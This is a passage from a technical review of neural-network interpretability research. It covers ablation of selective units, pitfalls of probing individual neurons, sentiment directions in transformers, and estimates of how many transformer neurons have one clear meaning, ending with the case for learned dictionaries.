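The new classifier also had an advantage over the language model because it learned new weights for the remaining 4,095 units and could use any sentiment information they still carried. The language model's output layer has fixed weights. If those weights draw sentiment mainly from one unit, copies in other units would help the model little when that unit failed. In the two-neuron example, this is the network with u = 1 and v = 0, where b holds a perfect copy but the output doesn't use it.

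One could test whether the language model needs the unit by holding it at zero or at its average while the network reads, leaving the weights unchanged, and measuring how much worse the network predicts the next byte, especially in words of praise or complaint. Donnelly and Roegiest did not run this test. The nearest evidence is Radford's experiment, which held the unit at a fixed value in the running network. It suggests that the network uses the unit when it writes, but we still don't know whether the network could manage without it.

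The same distinction resolves much of the apparent conflict between Donnelly and Roegiest's result and that of Dalvi and colleagues, who did far more damage by erasing top-ranked neurons than by erasing bottom-ranked ones. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, find the two hard to reconcile. But Dalvi's team erased neurons inside working networks, whereas Donnelly and Roegiest removed a column from a classifier's input, so both results could hold in the same network.

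### Selective units in image classifiers

Researchers on vision had a sharper version of this dispute, and they did switch units off in the running network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, asked whether the units that respond most selectively are the ones a network depends on. They measured a unit's selectivity for classes of image as

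selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activity on its favourite class and μ_rest is its average over all the other classes. A unit that averages 9 on bedrooms and 1 on everything else scores 0.8. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and a unit that responds to one class only scores 1.

They then set each unit to zero and measured the effect on the network's loss. In the convolutional networks, a unit was a feature map, the grid of values that one detector produces across an image. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the increase in loss was 0.095. In an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a larger collection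 of photographs, removing selective units did no more harm than removing others.

The negative correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm done by removing it may partly reflect differences between layers. Selectivity rises towards the later layers of these networks, while removing a unit does more harm in the early ones, so pooling the layers would produce a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any of them. When Morcos and colleagues looked at each layer separately, the early layers accounted for most of the relationship and the later ones showed none.

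They also found that networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels depended more on individual units than networks that had learned real ones. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled photographs, the five that did best on new images withstood the loss of units better than the five that did worst. They suggested that studying a network through its most selective units may mislead, but added that they had measured selectivity for classes and could not say whether the result held for features such as wheels or fur.

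Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong measure of a unit's importance. They studied AlexNet and ResNet18, and their main example is a unit that responds to beds in a version of AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 per cent on youth hostels and by 15 per cent on bedrooms. Removing a unit for waterfalls cut accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 per cent.

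Averaging hides such damage. If accuracy on one of 365 classes falls by 23 points and nothing else changes, overall accuracy falls by 0.06 points. For much the same reason, the importance of one of Lakretz's number units was hard to see on natural sentences.

The bed unit is another chosen example, and the largest of 365 drops in class accuracy will be fairly large by luck alone. But Zhou and colleagues measured every unit in the layer and found that more than half caused a drop of over 10 points in at least one class. They also tested random directions, by rotating the layer's activity at random, zeroing one coordinate and rotating back. These directions had the same 365 chances to produce a large drop, yet their largest drops were smaller. So the units in this network specialise more than a search over classes would explain.

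A specialised unit may not be enough to recognise a class on its own, and it can be hard to label. Removing the five units that mattered most to a class lowered accuracy on it by an average of 28 per cent, and removing the top ten lowered it by more than 40 per cent, which suggests that recognising a class takes a small group of units. Zhou and colleagues also tried to predict, from a unit's selectivity for each class, which class would lose the most accuracy if the unit were removed. They trained the predictor on three networks and tested it on two others, where it was right for 38 per cent of units. That is far better than guessing among 365 classes, so selectivity is informative, but a label based on it would name the wrong class for about six units in ten. Some of these errors are mild. The bed unit, for instance, matters more for recognising youth hostels than bedrooms.

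### Training networks without selective units

Removing a unit from a trained network cannot show whether the network had to develop selective units, because the rest of the network learned its weights with that unit present. And if several units carry the same information, removing any one of them may do no harm even though the information is essential.

Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training. They added a term to the loss:

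loss = classification error − α × (average selectivity)

A negative α penalises selective units during training, and a positive α rewards them. The researchers trained 20 networks for each setting. In ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the ordinary networks had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57 per cent. At α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60 per cent. Selectivity could fall to 0.12 before the gain disappeared. In another network, trained on CIFAR-10, they reduced selectivity by a factor of about 20 and lost only about 2 points of accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength they tried, and by α = 5 accuracy on Tiny ImageNet was about 25 per cent.

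A network trained under such a penalty might still be selective along directions that combine several units, as the view of concepts as directions would suggest. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective weighted combinations of units. In most of the network, the selectivity of these combinations also fell as the penalty grew, so selectivity had not simply moved from single units to combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, it hardly changed, which is consistent with those layers encoding class information in directions shared among units.

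Selective units are therefore unnecessary for good image classification, and too much selectivity is harmful. But a network trained without the penalty may still use a selective unit that it develops, and Zhou's bed unit is useful in the network that has it. Leavitt and Morcos limit their conclusion to image classifiers. No comparable experiment has trained a language model on reviews while penalising units that track sentiment. Such an experiment would be a good test of whether the sentiment unit helps the model or is just one of many convenient arrangements.

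### When a ranking of neurons is misleading

Many studies of language models rank neurons with a probe, a classifier trained to predict some property from the model's activity. They then test the ranking by giving the same probe only the top few neurons. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, point out that a high score may reflect a good probe rather than a good ranking, since a good probe can do well even with poorly ranked neurons.

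They separated the two by swapping rankings between probes. Their main model was multilingual BERT, and they tested properties such as tense, number and gender in nine languages. Their "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of the vector that represents a word between layers, not MLP neurons. One probe was linear and ranked neurons by weight size. The other assumed that each neuron's values follow a normal distribution and added neurons one by one according to how much each helped.

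In almost half of 156 combinations of language, property and layer, good rankings did better than random ones, which did better than reversed ones, as expected. In the others, one probe eventually did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own best neurons. The winning probe often did better partly because it memorised which words had which label, which it could do with almost any neurons. With small sets of neurons, the linear probe even did better with the other probe's ranking than with its own. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to Dalvi's comparison of the best and worst tenths of a network's neurons, because it gave the same kind of classifier two different lists.

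Antverg and Belinkov's other objection is that a probe finds information which the model encodes but may not use. They changed the top-ranked coordinates in the running model and counted how often the model predicted the right word in the wrong form, such as "made" for "makes". Setting coordinates to zero was surprisingly ineffective. In most cases, they could zero about 400 of the 768 in layer 2 before the output changed at all. They had more success when they moved each coordinate towards its average for the other form:

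new value = old value + α × (average for the other form − average for the present form)

In a test of Spanish gender, researchers zeroed 50 coordinates in layer 2, and 1 per cent of the model's predictions were wrong. None of these errors was the intended one, the right word in the wrong gender. When they shifted the same 50 coordinates instead, 49 per cent of predictions were wrong, and 37 per cent of all predictions had the intended error. Someone who had only tried zeroing would have concluded that the model did not use these coordinates.

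However, the shift is drastic. α was 8 for the top-ranked coordinate, which therefore moved eight times the distance between the two averages, and decreased down the ranking. Moving the top coordinate this far shows that later layers can respond to it, but the model may depend on it much less at its normal values.

The ranking that worked best here needed no probe and ordered coordinates by the difference between their averages for each form. Interventions based on it usually changed more words as intended, with fewer coordinates, than those based on either probe's ranking. The most accurate probe's ranking generally did worst. The neurons from which a property is easiest to read only partly overlap with those through which it is easiest to change.

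### Sentiment in transformers

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, searched the residual streams of GPT-2, Pythia and several other transformers for a direction that represents sentiment. They used short made-up film reviews that differed only in their adjectives and verbs. Several methods gave similar directions. One method divided the vectors for 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives into two clusters and took the line between the centres.

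They then removed the direction from the running model, a kind of test that was never done on the LSTM's sentiment unit. They asked a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters to label SST reviews as positive or negative, and kept only reviews that it labelled correctly, so accuracy started at 100 per cent. Replacing the model's position along the sentiment direction with its average, at every word and in every layer, cut accuracy to 62 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Any disturbance could only lower a perfect score, but removing random directions lowered it by less than 1 point. On longer IMDB reviews, removing the sentiment direction cut accuracy to 57 per cent.

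Tigges and colleagues removed the direction without retraining the model, so the later layers received only what remained. The model depends on this direction for most of its performance on the task. It still scored 12 points above chance on SST after the removal, so either it had another source of information or the direction they found was slightly off. They also found that the model gathers information about sentiment at punctuation marks. Removing the direction at commas alone lowered accuracy to 82 per cent.

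Their results include another example of a method that identifies sentiment well but finds a direction with less effect on the model's output. Besides clustering, they used logistic regression and a method that searches for the direction with the greatest effect on the output. In the first layer of the larger Pythia model, the logistic regression direction identified positive and negative words with 90.5 per cent accuracy, against 80.8 per cent for the direction chosen for its effect. But when they swapped the values along a direction between reviews of opposite sentiment in a smaller Pythia model, swapping along the direction chosen for its effect reversed 53.5 per cent of the model's verdicts on SST phrases, while using the logistic regression direction reversed only 16.8 per cent.

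This work is consistent with the earlier finding in the LSTM because, as Tigges and colleagues note, a sentiment neuron is also a linear representation of sentiment. The study also does not rule out sentiment neurons in transformers, since it focused on attention heads and left the role of MLP neurons largely for later work.

### Single neurons in recent models

Researchers have since intervened on individual MLP neurons in transformers. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) adds a constant to one neuron at every token of the prompt and the answer, to test whether this is enough to control a model's bias in investment advice. Like Radford's experiment with the sentiment unit, this cannot show that the model needs the neuron.

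Other interventions stay closer to what the model normally does. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) compares four ways of changing a set of neurons in small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models: setting them to zero, to their average, to their values on another prompt, or to their values on a specially chosen prompt. The choice would matter for a neuron like the sentiment unit, whose values fall into two separate clusters. Its average would lie between them, at a value it seldom takes, whereas a value from another review would usually be one the network can handle.

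The same study measures the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and for an alternative, which can reveal an effect that accuracy misses. If an intervention reduces the gap from 4 to 1, the answer stays the same but the model's preference for it falls by three-quarters. But the interventions act only at the last token of the prompt, so they would miss a neuron that acted at an earlier token, as Pythia's sentiment direction partly does at commas.

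In 2026, Arora and colleagues found a single neuron with a substantial role in a model's reasoning. They studied questions that require a model to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, such as from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The neuron responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. In most of their examples, varying its strength could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This undoes only the last step of the reasoning. The researchers had picked this neuron because it had the highest estimated influence in its group, so its effect is probably larger than a typical neuron's.

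## How many transformer neurons have one clear meaning

Researchers singled out Arora's state-capital neuron, as they did the sentiment unit, so it cannot show how common clear neurons are. Karpathy gave an estimate of 5 per cent without stating a test or a sample. Later researchers stated both for transformers, but they used very different tests, and their results for ordinary models range from about 0.3 to about 35 per cent.

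### Two minutes per neuron

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, drew neurons at random from transformers with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters. For each neuron, one of the researchers read about 20 snippets of text that strongly activated it, with the active words highlighted. The researcher had a minute or two to decide whether a single rule or category explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest activations. The category could be as narrow as the word "apple" or as broad as any phrase about music.

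The purpose was to test a new activation function that might make neurons clearer. A softmax linear unit, or SoLU, replaces each value x in a layer as follows:

SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The fraction is close to 1 for a value much larger than the others in the layer and small for one of many similar values. In a layer of four neurons, for example, a feature on a single neuron, (2, 0, 0, 0), becomes (1.42, 0, 0, 0) and keeps 71 per cent of its length. A feature of the same length spread over all four, (1, 1, 1, 1), becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) and keeps 25 per cent. This difference makes training more likely to put features on single neurons.

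At each size, the raters judged 60 neurons from an ordinary model and 60 from a SoLU model, without knowing which was which. In the models with up to 40 layers, about 35 per cent of the ordinary neurons and about 60 per cent of the SoLU neurons passed. With 64 layers, 20 of the ordinary neurons (33 per cent) and 25 of the SoLU neurons (42 per cent) passed, a difference small enough to be chance. For all 300 ordinary neurons, the sampling error is only about 5 percentage points either way.

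Differences between the raters mattered more. One of the three passed only about 20 per cent of the ordinary neurons, while the other two passed about 40 per cent. When they discussed their ratings afterwards, the stricter rater seemed to have been less willing to ignore small activations.

A pass also falls well short of understanding. About a third of the neurons passed in the ordinary models, one of which had only one layer. Yet Elhage and colleagues write that before SoLU they had made very little progress understanding the first MLP layer of any model, despite significant effort.

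The higher share for SoLU models is harder to trust than the share for ordinary models. SoLU on its own made a model perform like one 30 to 50 per cent smaller. The researchers recovered the lost performance by adding a normalising step after SoLU, but this step enlarges any vector that SoLU has shrunk, so the model may again be able to use features spread across many neurons. To check, one of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". After the normalising step, weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to either word. The sorting was informal and not blinded.

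The researchers later added a caveat to the paper. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning when strongly active would usually have one meaning in general. Further experiments made them doubt this, especially for models that, like SoLU models, are designed to give strong activations a single meaning.

### GPT-4 as the judge

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human rater with GPT-4, which made it possible to cover a whole model. First, an "explainer" model receives texts with a neuron's activation on each token and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to (Atkinson and Feucht, *Automated Interpretability*, 2024). GPT-4 then receives only the explanation and some text, and predicts the neuron's activations. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations (*Automatically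 Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, 2024).

OpenAI researchers generated and scored explanations for all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. Their post, "Language models can explain neurons in language models", reports that over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had explanations scoring at least 0.8. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting".

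A low score has several possible causes. The neuron may be polysemantic, or it may represent one property that people have no word for. GPT-4 may also have missed a simple pattern. Its explanations were worse than those written by people, and the average score rose when the researchers used a more capable explainer or had GPT-4 think up counterexamples and revise its explanation. The 0.3 per cent therefore partly reflects how capable GPT-4 was in 2023. The method also worked less well on larger models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain.

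A high score does not guarantee a single meaning either. Consider again the imaginary neuron that takes values around 9 on chess notation and around 6 on "whereas" in contracts. Suppose that both are rare and equally common, and that GPT-4 explains the neuron as a chess detector. The correlation between the explanation's predictions and the real activations would be about

√(9² / (9² + 6²)) = √(81/117) ≈ 0.83

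so the neuron would count as well explained, although the explanation misses half of the occasions on which it is active. If the contracts were three times as common as the chess, the correlation would fall to 0.65 and the neuron would fail. Whether a second meaning shows up in the score depends on how often it occurs in the text used for scoring.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applies two stricter tests to the same explanations. The first checks whether the neuron is active on all texts that mention the concept the explanation names, and on no others. The second intervenes on the neuron to check whether it carries the concept's influence to the model's output. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and the neurons had little or none of the causal effect the explanations implied.

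### Neurons that recur in five training runs

Another approach is to count the neurons that reappear in separately trained models, which can be done without a judge. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, expected these neurons to be more likely than others to have one meaning, so that counting them would give a rough idea of how many neurons have one meaning. Bau's team had used recurrence in a similar way to rank the neurons of translation networks.

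They took five copies of GPT2-medium that differed only in their random seeds. For each neuron in the first copy, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four, over 100 million tokens. With so many candidates, the best match will be fairly good even for a neuron with no real counterpart. They therefore repeated the search after randomly rotating each layer of the other models, and subtracted the result:

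excess correlation = average over the four models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random direction)

The subtraction also tests whether features line up with individual neurons. If the models had learned the same features but represented them in arbitrary directions, a neuron's best match among the other model's neurons would be no better than its best match among random directions.

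The researchers called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, although they say that no threshold is principled. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3 per cent) met this threshold. The share was almost the same in Pythia-160M but 4.2 per cent in GPT2-small. The researchers considered whether larger models have fewer universal neurons, but left the question open because they had not tested larger models trained from several seeds.

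"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" found that universal neurons usually have clear interpretations, but it gives no percentage. Rather than relying only on top-activating examples, the researchers wrote several hundred automated tests. Each test measured how much of the variation in a neuron's activity could be explained by a simple label, such as whether a token contains a digit. The most common kind of universal neuron responds to one particular word or part of a word. Others respond to the position in the text, to whether the previous token contained a comma, to plurals, or to places in Canada. For 18 of the 26 letters, a universal neuron responds most strongly to the letter itself and more weakly to tokens beginning with it.

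The activity of universal neurons also fits the idea that each detects a single feature. They are usually inactive and occasionally very active, whereas the input to other neurons tends to follow a bell curve. In the later layers, almost all universal neurons have a clear effect on the output. For example, one makes the model less likely to produce tokens that contain an opening bracket.

Whether a neuron recurs across training runs is an imperfect guide to whether it has one clear meaning. One run may give a clear feature its own neuron while the others spread that feature over several, so the neuron is clear but not universal. Two neurons may also correlate highly because they share one common feature, yet differ in the rare features they respond to. Gurnee and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation for the many near-duplicate neurons they found within a single model.

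### The shares side by side

| Study | Model | Neurons examined | Test | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | Ordinary transformers, 1 to 40 layers | 240, drawn at random | A researcher finds one rule for 80 per cent of the strongest activations | About 35 per cent |
| Elhage and colleagues | Ordinary transformer, 64 layers | 60, drawn at random | Same | 33 per cent |
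| Elhage and colleagues | SoLU transformers, 1 to 40 layers | 240, drawn at random | Same | About 60 per cent |
| Elhage and colleagues | SoLU transformer, 64 layers | 60, drawn at random | Same | 42 per cent |
| Bills and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 | GPT-4's explanation scores at least 0.8 | Over 0.3 per cent |
| Gurnee and colleagues | GPT2-medium | All 98,304 | Excess correlation above 0.5 with neurons in four other training runs | About 1.3 per cent |
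| Gurnee and colleagues | Pythia-160M | All 36,864 | Same | About 1.3 per cent |
| Gurnee and colleagues | GPT2-small | All 36,864 | Same | 4.2 per cent |

These tests measure different things, so it would be a mistake to average their shares or assume that the true value must lie between them. A neuron that responds strongly to music and weakly to a dozen other things could pass the human raters' test, since they looked mainly at strong activations, but fail GPT-4's test if the weak activations were frequent enough to lower the correlation. A neuron for one obscure file format might have an excellent explanation but no counterpart in another training run.

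The thresholds are also arbitrary. Lowering the required score from 0.8 to 0.6 would make more of GPT-2 XL's neurons count as well explained. The models differ in size, design and training text, but most of the hundredfold gap between 0.3 and 35 per cent probably comes from the tests. The test behind the higher figure requires a plausible label, while the one behind the lower figure requires accurate predictions of the neuron's activity.

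### Searching Pythia for a hundred features

In their 2023 study of the Pythia models, Gurnee and colleagues chose a set of features and asked how many neurons each one needs. The results show which features tend to have their own neurons and which tend to share them. Because the researchers chose which features to look for, the study cannot tell us what fraction of all neurons have one clear meaning.

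Their method, sparse probing, trains a logistic regression to detect a feature using at most k of a layer's neurons. If a single neuron is enough, the feature may have its own neuron. Finding the best k neurons is hard because one layer of the one-billion-parameter Pythia has 8,192 neurons, which can be combined in about 92 billion sets of three. The researchers first kept the neurons whose average activity differed most between texts with and without the feature. They then repeatedly trained a probe and discarded the neurons with the smallest weights. For small k, they could also use an exact method that provably finds the best set among the remaining neurons. They scored every probe on text that was not used to train it.

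"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" tested more than 100 features in seven models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features included the language of speeches in the European Parliament, the programming language of source code, parts of speech, verb tense, capital letters, mathematical notation, and the occupations of named people.

#### Compound words in the early layers

The clearest evidence of sharing came from 21 compound terms such as "social security", which mean something different from their separate words. For each term, the researchers collected 2,000 short passages that ended with it, 4,000 that ended with the first word followed by something else, and 4,000 that ended with the second word preceded by something else. A neuron that merely responds to "social" or "security" also responds to that word in other phrases, so it cannot distinguish the full term.

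Many single neurons could identify a phrase almost perfectly in the test, but on ordinary text they also responded to many unrelated phrases, as the "prime factors" neuron did. The model can still identify a phrase by combining several such neurons. Suppose three neurons each take the value 1 on "social security" and on a thousand other phrases, and 0 on everything else, with no overlap between the three lists of other phrases. Their sum is then 3 on "social security" and at most 1 on any other phrase, so a threshold of 2 separates it from everything else. The researchers found three neurons in one layer of Pythia that behave much like this. Their sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination the researchers observed.

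Two-word phrases are well suited to this arrangement because only one can end at a given position in a text. The worst errors in the toy networks occurred when two features were active at once, and that cannot happen here.

Two further results support the interpretation. Neurons in roughly the first quarter of the layers tend to have large input weights and large negative biases. Such a neuron responds little to weak inputs and strongly to a few specific ones, much as the negative biases in the toy networks removed small overlaps. The individual neurons also recognised the compound terms better than random combinations of neurons did. This counts against the simpler explanation that the features lie at arbitrary angles to the neurons but do not outnumber them.

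However, a direct demonstration of superposition requires finding more features than neurons, and the researchers recovered only 21 terms from layers with thousands of neurons each. They argue that there must be more features than neurons because the number of phrases and facts worth storing is enormous. GPT-3, for instance, has roughly five million neurons and probably stores facts about more people than that. This is plausible, and together with the three "social security" neurons it makes a good case for superposition in the early layers, but the researchers inferred the number of features rather than measuring it.

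#### Languages and code in the middle layers

The researchers expected broad properties of a passage, such as being in French, to be important enough to have their own neurons. They averaged each neuron's activity over a passage and found single neurons, mostly in the middle layers, that were active almost only in French, in the programming language Go, or in American patent documents. The Go neuron responds to the word "return" in Go but not in other programming languages.

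Ablation supported these interpretations. Setting a neuron to zero made the model's predictions worse on the matching kind of text and hardly affected its predictions on other text. Removing one neuron increased the loss on French text by an average of 8 per cent in the 70-million-parameter Pythia, but by only 0.2 per cent in the largest model.

Gurnee and colleagues believe that these neurons have a single meaning but say that this is extremely difficult to prove. The French neuron also responds to French names in English text, and many of the code neurons stop activating inside comments. Refining the labels to cover both cases is sensible, but a flexible enough label can fit almost any exception. A neuron might also respond to something so rare that a random sample of text would never contain it.

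They also reported failed searches, which are usually missing from this literature. No small set of neurons detected whether a factual statement was false. The probe kept improving until it used about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90 per cent accuracy in the best layer. The researchers suspect that even then it was detecting surprise rather than falsehood. Prefixes and suffixes did not have dedicated neurons either. Single neurons tracked people's gender and occupation, but ablating them had very little effect when the model had to state these facts.

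#### The effect of model size

On average, larger models needed fewer neurons to represent a feature. As the models grew, the number fell for programming languages and facts about people but changed little for parts of speech and compound words. For some of the simplest features of the text, the smallest models used the fewest neurons.

The researchers suggest two opposing causes. A larger model has room to learn rarer features, and some of these get their own neurons. But it can also split one broad feature into several narrow ones. A small model may have a single neuron for words in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting in online posts. A probe for capitals would then need several neurons, even if each had a clear meaning.

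For this reason, a feature that needs several neurons is not necessarily in superposition. The researchers give the example of a probe for living female footballers, which might need one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for football. The feature would look as if it were spread over shared neurons, although each neuron represents a single property.

### One unit, a different meaning in each dataset

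The human ratings and most neuron labels depend on someone seeing a real pattern in a list of strongly activating texts. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how a pattern can be real in such a list and still mislead readers about the unit.

Researchers often use BERT, a transformer that reads a whole passage at once, to turn sentences into vectors. Durrani and colleagues (2020) had encouraged the study of single units by finding that elements of linguistic knowledge could be traced to individual neurons or small groups. Bolukbasi and colleagues, who cite this result, took BERT's final vector for each sentence, which has 768 coordinates, and treated each coordinate as a neuron. They ran 624,712 sentences through the model, drawn from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, a random selection of Wikipedia, and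 online novels.

Among the Quora questions, the sentences that most strongly activated unit 221 were about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, they opened with a date and described an event, such as a battle or a recording contract. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have had a clear label for the unit and twenty good examples to support it.

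To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues collected the ten most activating sentences for each of 25 randomly chosen units and 33 random directions, along with 29 random sets of ten sentences. Two people checked each set, without knowing which kind it was, for a property that at least three of the sentences shared.

| What the ten sentences were | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
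|---|---|---|---|
| Most activating for a unit | 20 of 25 (80 per cent) | 2 | 3 |
| Most activating for a random direction | 27 of 33 (82 per cent) | 6 | 0 |
| Chosen at random | 4 of 29 (14 per cent) | 11 | 14 |

The patterns in the first two rows were real, because they were much more common than in random sentences. They also covered more of the list, nearly seven sentences in ten on average. But each unit had about 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets, so most of the labels would not have held on different text.

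#### Why the patterns change

The four datasets contain very different sentences, and BERT represents them in different regions of its 768-dimensional space. A simple linear classifier could identify a sentence's dataset with high accuracy. Within each region, BERT places similar sentences close together. Suppose a unit takes values of about 0.9 on questions about songs, 0.8 on dated events and 0.7 on people taking things out of pockets. If each group happens to have the highest values in its own dataset, each dataset's top ten sentences will look uniform, even though the unit does not track songs, dates or pockets in general.

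Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT could represent a concept such as mathematics:

- As a global direction: from any starting point, sentences about mathematics become more common as one moves along it.
- As a dataset-level direction: this happens only in the region where one dataset's sentences lie.
- As a local concept: sentences about mathematics form a cluster, but no direction leads to more of them.

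To look for directions, they divided a dataset's sentences into five equal groups by a unit's activation and checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily from group to group. Only 2 of the 120 possible orders of five groups are steady, so chance alone would produce a steady trend 1.7 per cent of the time. In each dataset, between 23 and 30 per cent of the combinations of unit and word were steady, but only 1.9 per cent were steady in all four. If the datasets were independent, chance would produce a trend that was steady in all four about once in 13 million combinations, so BERT does have some global directions. But most of the trends held in only one or two datasets.

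To test the role of local clusters, the researchers compared the top ten sentences for a unit with each sentence's nearest neighbours in the full space. If a pattern comes from a cluster, the top sentences should be about as similar to one another as to their nearest neighbours. The overlap was 0.026 for units with a pattern and 0.010 for units without one. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but both values are close to zero on a scale that ends at 1. The result shows that clusters contribute to the patterns, but it is weaker evidence for the researchers' conclusion that clusters are the main source.

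The last cause was the annotators, some of whom found patterns nearly three times as often as others. Annotators reported a pattern in 19 of 58 individual judgments of random sentences, or about a third.

#### What carries over to MLP neurons

Bolukbasi's units are coordinates of the residual stream, not neurons in the narrow sense used here. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so it is unsurprising that these units did no better than random directions. MLP neurons may well do better, and the recurrence of universal neurons suggests that some do.

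However, reading only the strongest activations is a problem for any unit. A top-twenty list leaves out moderate activations, such as the chess neuron's response to contracts, and negative examples, which are texts that fit the label but don't activate the neuron. Elhage's raters saw negative examples only when they appeared in the same snippet as a strong activation, so a neuron that responds to just a tenth of all phrases about music could have passed as a music neuron.

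### How wrong the shares could be

A quick test makes errors in both directions. Let t be the true share of neurons with one meaning, m the share of those neurons that the raters miss, and f the share of the other neurons that they pass by mistake. The share that passes is then

t(1 − m) + (1 − t)f

Nobody has measured m or f for Elhage's raters, but we can see what different values would imply for the 35 per cent.

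| Clear neurons missed (m) | Unclear neurons passed (f) | True share (t) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 5 per cent | 46 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 20 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 0 | 33 per cent | 3 per cent |

The last row uses the rate at which Bolukbasi's annotators saw patterns in random sentences. That rate is almost certainly too pessimistic, because Elhage's raters needed one rule to cover 80 per cent of the strongest activations, while Bolukbasi's needed a pattern in only three sentences out of ten. But a neuron with one strong meaning and several weak ones is far more likely to pass by mistake than a random set of sentences is. Elhage's raters had no control snippets, so we cannot tell from the ratings where the true rate lies between these cases. Elhage's later caveat about weak activations suggests that f is not small.

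GPT-4's scores also have errors in both directions. The chess neuron would wrongly pass, while a neuron with a simple meaning would fail if GPT-4 described it badly. The illusion is less likely to distort the universality counts, because they use a neuron's activity on all 100 million tokens instead of its highest values. But it could inflate the claim that universal neurons are usually clear. The automatic tests reduce this risk somewhat where they apply, but they work best for words, positions and grammar. For broad topics, the researchers had to rely on rougher labels.

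### Better descriptions

Researchers have since trained models to write descriptions of neurons and to predict activations from them. They also generate several descriptions for each neuron and keep the one with the best score. This makes good descriptions easier to produce, and it should reduce the number of simple neurons that fail because the explainer missed the pattern. The chosen description needs to be scored again on new text, because picking the highest score can inflate it, just as it can when a neuron is chosen from a large search.

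A neuron can have an accurate description and still have several meanings. "Chess notation, or 'whereas' in contracts" would describe the imaginary neuron almost perfectly, and a capable explainer allowed a long answer might well find it. The neuron would then count as well explained but remain just as polysemantic. The share of neurons with accurate descriptions can therefore rise a long way without any change in the share with one meaning. To count neurons with one meaning, researchers would have to limit each description to a single category and include weak activations and texts from several sources in the scoring.

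*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) follows five GPT-2 models through training and finds that over 80 per cent of the neurons that are universal at one stage remain so at later ones. Ablating universal neurons significantly increases the loss and changes the models' predictions, with a disproportionately large effect in the first layer. These findings make it less likely that universal neurons are accidental leftovers from early training, a possibility that Gurnee and colleagues had raised for the near-duplicates. They concern the stability and influence of universal neurons, so they do not change the estimate of how many neurons have one clear meaning.

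## Whether learned dictionaries give clearer units than neurons

If a model stores its features as directions shared among neurons, researchers who want units with one meaning should study those directions rather than individual neurons. Dictionary learning tries to find them in the model's recorded activity. It looks for a large set of directions, called a dictionary, such that adding up a few of them reproduces the activity on any piece of text. Researchers usually do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the larger model's activations.

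An alternative to learned dictionaries is to train a model whose neurons are clear to begin with, as Elhage and colleagues tried to do with SoLU. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Monosemanticity* that they spent a long time on this approach and gave it up. Even when they trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which makes superposition impossible, the neurons mixed unrelated features.

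Bricken and colleagues argue that mixing features in one neuron can lower the loss. Suppose a layer has a single neuron that is either on or off, and every text has exactly one of four equally common features, each of which determines a different next token. If the neuron is on only for the first feature, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on for two of the features, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. Bricken and colleagues doubt that any change of architecture would make a language model fully monosemantic.

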